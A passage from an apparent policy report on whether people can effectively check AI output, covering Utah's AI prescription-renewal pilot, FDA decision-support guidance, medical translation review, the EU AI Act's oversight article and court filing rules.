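In the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information about the rest. After a second doctor reviewed the doubtful cases, at least one doctor had found 97% of the renewal recommendations appropriate. When the system declined to renew, the doctors agreed 69% of the time and otherwise thought it too cautious.

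These doctors objected to some renewals rather than approving everything, as Green might have feared they would. But the 97% figure is generous, because only the objections went to a second doctor, whose review could raise the score but not lower it. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other, so a second doctor might well have questioned some of the renewals the first approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, they had no easy way to notice.

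Before the launch, the company had reported that its system chose a treatment plan in line with the clinician's in 99% of cases (Managed Healthcare Executive (2026)). Those cases were urgent-care consultations by video or telephone, not renewals. The first-round figure for renewals was lower, which is a good reason to test a model on the use the deployer plans to offer.

Later figures come from Doctronic's reports to the state, which journalists obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. That is about 0.6% of all requests, or more than 2% of the renewals the AI completed if all 13 were among them. The company says no patient has come to harm.

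#### Compared with an ordinary refill

Supporters of the pilot can reply that ordinary refills involve less checking than the licensing board implies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that busy clinics often approve refills from a queue without much individual review, and that pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. It also cites estimates linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to not taking medicines as prescribed, and showing that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. A patient who would otherwise run out of blood-pressure pills may be much better off with an imperfectly checked refill than with none.

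The comparison is fair, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is candid about its limits. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Recent test results also matter most in long-term illness. And some patients who use the service would otherwise have seen their doctor, who might have noticed that their condition had changed. Whether the pilot does more good than harm depends on how many patients would otherwise have seen their doctor and how many would not. About three months after the launch, the Office had no robust evidence of benefits, because most of the relevant measurements were due in later phases.

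The Office decided not to require access to a patient's full medical record. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a doctor, and record their reasons if they declined. One of its arguments was that the list already excluded the drugs for which recent test results matter most. Yet the same memorandum proposed that patients on two listed blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, should have current laboratory results on file, and that patients on chlorthalidone, a listed diuretic, should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Limiting which drugs were on the list evidently protected patients less than the argument required.

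Missing records also make the system worse at abstaining. It is supposed to pass doubtful cases to a doctor, but a case won't look doubtful if the only sign of a kidney problem is in a laboratory report the system doesn't have. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For the riskier drugs, the Office proposed questions that patients can answer themselves. Anyone renewing a blood thinner would have to answer questions about unusual bruising, recent use of aspirin and planned operations, and a single "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first supply would last only 30 days.

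Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for its AI, but its terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If an error cost a patient $20,000, the company would bear only 1% of the loss under a $200 limit, so skipping a check could be in its own financial interest. The Office proposed lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot, and the state's slides list updated terms among the improvements. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper nevertheless reported at the end of August that the terms capped damages.

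#### Where the pilot stands

The company told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. In October, Utah announced outside evaluators and more health-care pilots, including ones for acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The experiment now also includes the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

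Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who is also on the state's list of advisers, considers most of the drugs in the Doctronic pilot low-risk. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she warns instead about scope creep, where approval for one use of AI quickly leads to a much larger role than anyone first expected. Doctors' agreement with a system about blood-pressure refills is little evidence that its advice on acne is sound, so each new use needs its own test. In November, ten volunteer clinicians were still reviewing Doctronic's figures for the state. If they had the patients' laboratory results and doctors' notes, they could learn more than the company's own reviewers did by counting the renewals that looked safe only because the system hadn't seen the whole record.

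## Laws and policies that depend on someone being able to check

The clinicians reviewing Doctronic's figures can judge them only from the records they receive. Laws that rely on human checking often have the same problem. A government can require a person to check a machine's output, but this achieves little if that person lacks the evidence, time or skill to find a mistake.

| Rule | Who has to be able to check | Position in December 2026 |
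|---|---|---|
| US test for clinical decision software | A doctor or other health professional | In force, with new guidance from January |
| US rule on machine translation in health care | A qualified human translator | In force |
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | People assigned to oversee the system | Adopted, but not applicable until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US rule on federal court filings | Whoever signs the filing | In force |

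### Software that a doctor can second-guess

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In December 2016, Congress removed some software from that category. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart trace
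- it works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines
- it gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace that person's judgment
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software

The last condition writes into law the argument that the FDA doesn't need to regulate software as a device if a doctor can check the software's advice. A program that fails this condition isn't banned, but its maker has to follow the rules for devices.

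FDA issued its latest guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, and software makers can meet the conditions in other ways. It recommends that they explain in plain language who the software is for, what information it needs, and how they developed and tested it. In one example, a program lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, names the clinical guidelines it applies, describes how the patient's details match them, and points out any expected information missing from the record.

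A doctor who sees that a test result is missing can look for it before choosing a treatment. She can also notice that the program has applied a guideline to the wrong kind of patient. She is less likely to catch a wrong diagnosis entered in the record years ago, because the program's reasoning from it will look correct.

Recommendations from a statistical model are also harder to check than those from a published guideline. The FDA recommends that makers describe the data and studies they used to validate the model. That information helps a doctor decide how far to trust the system, but it doesn't show whether a particular recommendation is right for her patient.

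#### Decisions that can't wait

The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the advice. For example, a program that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that can poison patients, can be exempt from device regulation. A program that estimates whether a patient already has digoxin poisoning and indicates treatment with an antidote is regulated as a device, because it gives a specific instruction and the doctor has to act quickly.

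The threshold for urgency is less clear. The guidance treats a program that predicts future heart trouble more leniently than one that predicts it within the next 24 hours. But at a public meeting in March, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that a program that warns of harm within 24 hours doesn't necessarily fail. The law firm Covington complains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

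The FDA also argues that urgency increases automation bias because people have less time to consider other information. This is plausible, but the guidance cites only one conference paper, from 2004, to support it. A doctor who has treated hundreds of similar emergencies may spot bad advice in seconds that a newly qualified doctor might miss even with an hour to check.

The new guidance also relaxes the FDA's approach to programs that recommend only one option. The FDA normally expects a list, because a single instruction could replace the doctor's judgment. It now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic. To check such a recommendation, a doctor has to know which antibiotics the program left out and why they were unsuitable.

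#### Whether the review happens

The test is whether the software enables a doctor to review its advice, regardless of how many doctors do. The guidance mentions that makers may sometimes need to test their designs on users. The FDA had no specific recommendation when asked in March what kind of testing would be good evidence.

The same official confirmed that software built on a language model can qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. This makes it rather worrying that physicians in the study described earlier resisted a model's wrong advice much less often when it came with a citation. If a maker follows the FDA's recommendation to show the software's sources, doctors could accept more of its mistakes.

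That study didn't isolate the effect of citations, so it can't answer the question. A maker could answer it by running a randomised test of its own display that includes some deliberately wrong recommendations.

Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers, such as a program that calculates a diabetic's insulin dose, still counts as a device under the law. The exemption is for professionals, so a maker can't escape regulation by arguing that patients can review the advice themselves. But the test depends on what the software is intended for, so it doesn't by itself settle whether a general chatbot is a device when someone asks it about insulin.

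### A translator for critical text

The American rule on medical translation is more specific about who must check. It applies to most hospitals because it covers health programmes that receive federal money, among others. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to services, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

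Instructions for taking a medicine clearly need a review, and a notice about visiting hours probably doesn't. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024) explains who counts as a qualified translator. Translators must have demonstrated that they can read and write both languages, handle specialised vocabulary, and translate accurately and impartially, so an employee's own assurance that they speak good Spanish isn't enough.

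This rule brings in someone who can read both versions, which neither the doctor nor the patient can do. A qualified translator should notice if the translation drops the "not" from "Do not take this medicine with food", or uses "descarga", the wrong word for leaving hospital. The translator is less likely to notice if the doctor wrote the wrong dose in English, because the Spanish will match it.

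The rule took effect in July 2024, and HHS gave hospitals until July 2025 to fully carry out the language requirements. A federal court has since struck down parts of the same regulation that concern gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against national-origin discrimination, which are the legal basis for the language requirements. In July, HHS (2026) ended disparate-impact liability under a related civil rights law, Title VI, so its regulations under that law no longer prohibit practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. The translation rule is in a separate regulation, and it is too early to tell whether its enforcement will weaken.

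#### How much a review is worth

The evidence behind the rule is old. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that the studies HHS cited when it proposed the rule all found unacceptably high error rates. Models have improved greatly since then, though far more in some languages than in others.

In the Seattle hospital study, clinically important errors appeared in 7% of the software's Spanish sections and 92% of its Somali ones. Suppose a review costs $10 a section and catches 80% of such errors. By the earlier rule for when a check is worth making, the review is worth making if an error costs more than about $180 on average in Spanish, or about $14 in Somali. The law requires the same review in both languages, so it doesn't help a hospital with one overworked translator decide which to review first.

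The 80% in that example is invented, because the study didn't test reviewers. It compared software with professionals who had translated the text themselves, and the professionals made some clinically important errors too. Someone who edits a fluent machine draft may miss more errors than someone who translates from the English, just as radiologists missed more cancers after a wrong suggestion. A hospital could test its reviewers by removing a "not" from some old instructions and seeing whether the reviewers put it back.

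#### Cost and delay

Insurers and health-care providers told HHS that machine translation can sometimes reduce costs, and other commenters asked for an exception in emergencies. Some wanted a human to check every machine translation. One of them pointed to a state health department's website that had turned "the vaccine is not required" into Spanish that meant "the vaccine is not necessary". The Spanish was fluent and could have persuaded readers that they didn't need a vaccine.

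HHS kept the review requirement because it thought machine translation still carried a significant risk of error. Its published reply on GovInfo says that in an emergency, if no other language help is available, a paramedic may reasonably use machine translation while somebody finds an interpreter. A qualified translator must then check the translation as soon as practicable. By then the paramedic may have given a drug because of a mistranslated answer about allergies, but the check can still correct the patient's record before the next dose.

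The reply is weaker when a patient goes home on a Friday and the translator isn't back until Monday. There is no emergency, and the hospital can't hand over an unchecked page about medicines. It must offer a qualified interpreter if the patient needs one, and the interpreter can explain the instructions before the patient leaves. But the patient may have forgotten the explanation by Saturday night. The earlier studies found that hospitals often wait days for professional translations and that many patients go home with instructions in English.

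Hospitals can reduce the cost of review by reusing text. If a translator charges $60 to review a standard sheet on wound care and 600 patients receive it, the review costs 10 cents per patient. The hospital can have the sheet ready in a dozen languages before anyone needs it. Translators then have more time for the instructions that doctors write for individual patients, where a wrong dose would do the most harm.

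### Europe's duty to keep automation bias in mind

Article 14 of the AI Act covers AI systems that the European Union classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and credit decisions. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

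The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July delayed them, National Law Review reports. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Until then, a company that lets an official approve a machine's decisions without reading them doesn't breach Article 14, though it may breach other laws.

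#### Errors the overseer never sees

The power to override an AI's output is useful only to someone who notices that it is wrong. Suppose a program ranks 400 job applicants and shows a recruiter the top 20. The recruiter can read those applications and reject a poor candidate. But if the program ranked an excellent candidate 300th, the recruiter doesn't see that application and so has no reason to suspect a mistake or override the ranking.

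An employer could deal with this by having the recruiter read a random sample of the rejected applications. If the program wrongly rejected 19 of the 380, a sample of 30 would have about an 80% chance of including at least one of them. The recruiter would need perhaps a few extra hours and permission to reopen the ranking. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that people who work on AI governance similarly say oversight depends on the overseer having enough knowledge of AI, training and authority to question the system.

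Telling overseers about automation bias is unlikely to be enough to prevent it. In the diagnostic trial described earlier, flawed suggestions misled physicians who had all taken a course on using AI. Providers shouldn't assume that a paragraph about automation bias in the manual will help overseers catch more errors.

#### Two people for one identification

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from their bodies, for example by comparing a face with a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. EU or national law may exempt uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate.

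Requiring two people to confirm a match can catch many more false matches than requiring one, depending on how independent their mistakes are. Suppose each person would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. Of 1,000 false matches, one person would let through 200. Two people whose mistakes were unrelated would both confirm only 40. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because blurred photographs mislead them both, they would both confirm 120.

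The second check also raises the share of true matches that are wrongly rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will reject nearly 10%. That may be worthwhile when a false match could lead to an arrest, but may not be when a true match would reunite a lost child with her parents.

#### Testing the overseer

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily address a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button by pressing it. It is much harder to find out whether an overseer would recognise when to press it, especially if the system rarely fails while anyone is watching.

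One way to test an overseer is to add known mistakes to their ordinary work. If a company plants 50 wrong outputs and the overseer catches 30, the detection rate is about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. The overseer shouldn't know which cases are tests, and the company has to remove the planted mistakes before they affect a real applicant. Measuring this rate would largely address Green's complaint that governments require oversight without showing that people can provide it. The rate would still be weak evidence of how well the overseer catches mistakes nobody thought to plant.

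### Lawyers who sign what a model wrote

In American federal courts, the duty to check a filing is older than chatbots and applies whether or not the signer used AI. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, anyone who signs a filing vouches that they have made a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* punished the lawyers under that rule, though he saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

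Lawyers can usually do the checks they are responsible for, because they have legal databases, know how to read a decision, and normally have some time before a deadline. But finding out whether a case exists takes much less work than finding out whether it supports the argument. Looking up 30 citations at a minute each takes half an hour and costs a client $150 at $300 an hour. Reading the 30 decisions at 20 minutes each takes ten hours and costs $3,000. A lawyer in a hurry may only look up the citations, which would catch the invented cases but miss the real ones that the model has misdescribed.

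The rule also applies to people who represent themselves. They may not have a subscription to a legal database, and may not realise that a higher court has overturned the decision they found. A court can make allowances for this when it judges whether their inquiry was reasonable, but they still lack the means to check more thoroughly.

Rule 11 penalties come after the filing, but the opposing lawyer and the judge usually read it before the court decides anything, so they can still catch an error before it affects the result. The opposing lawyer also has a strong incentive to look for one. This arrangement is much better than the recruiter's, where nobody argues for the applicant ranked 300th. Invented citations have continued to appear since *Mata*, though nobody can tell how many the threat of a fine has prevented.

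### What a warning asks of an ordinary reader

When the translation rule doesn't require human review, HHS recommends warning patients that the translation may contain errors. A patient who reads only Somali can't check it against the English. She can ask for an interpreter or ignore the translation, and ignoring it is easier unless the warning includes instructions for reaching an interpreter.

A general notice under a chatbot's answers has the same weakness for anyone who can't check them, such as the tenant with the translated letter. It also doesn't show which part of an answer is most likely to be wrong.

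A contract can shift the duty to check to an organization that is better able to do it. Suppose a developer lets a housing charity use its model on condition that a qualified person reviews anything about eviction. The charity can hire a bilingual worker, which the tenant can't. But the developer sees only the letters and translations that pass through its system, so it can't tell whether the worker read them carefully, skimmed them or didn't read them at all. It would have to ask the charity for records of corrections, and a month without any could mean either that the translations were perfect or that nobody had checked them.

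A deployer that has to rely on a warning can at least make it specific. A translated medicine sheet might tell the patient, in her own language, to show the page to a pharmacist before the first dose and ask whether the amount matches the English printed beside it. A pharmacist who speaks no Somali can compare "5 ml" with "15 ml", but he can't tell whether the word "not" is missing from the Somali instructions.
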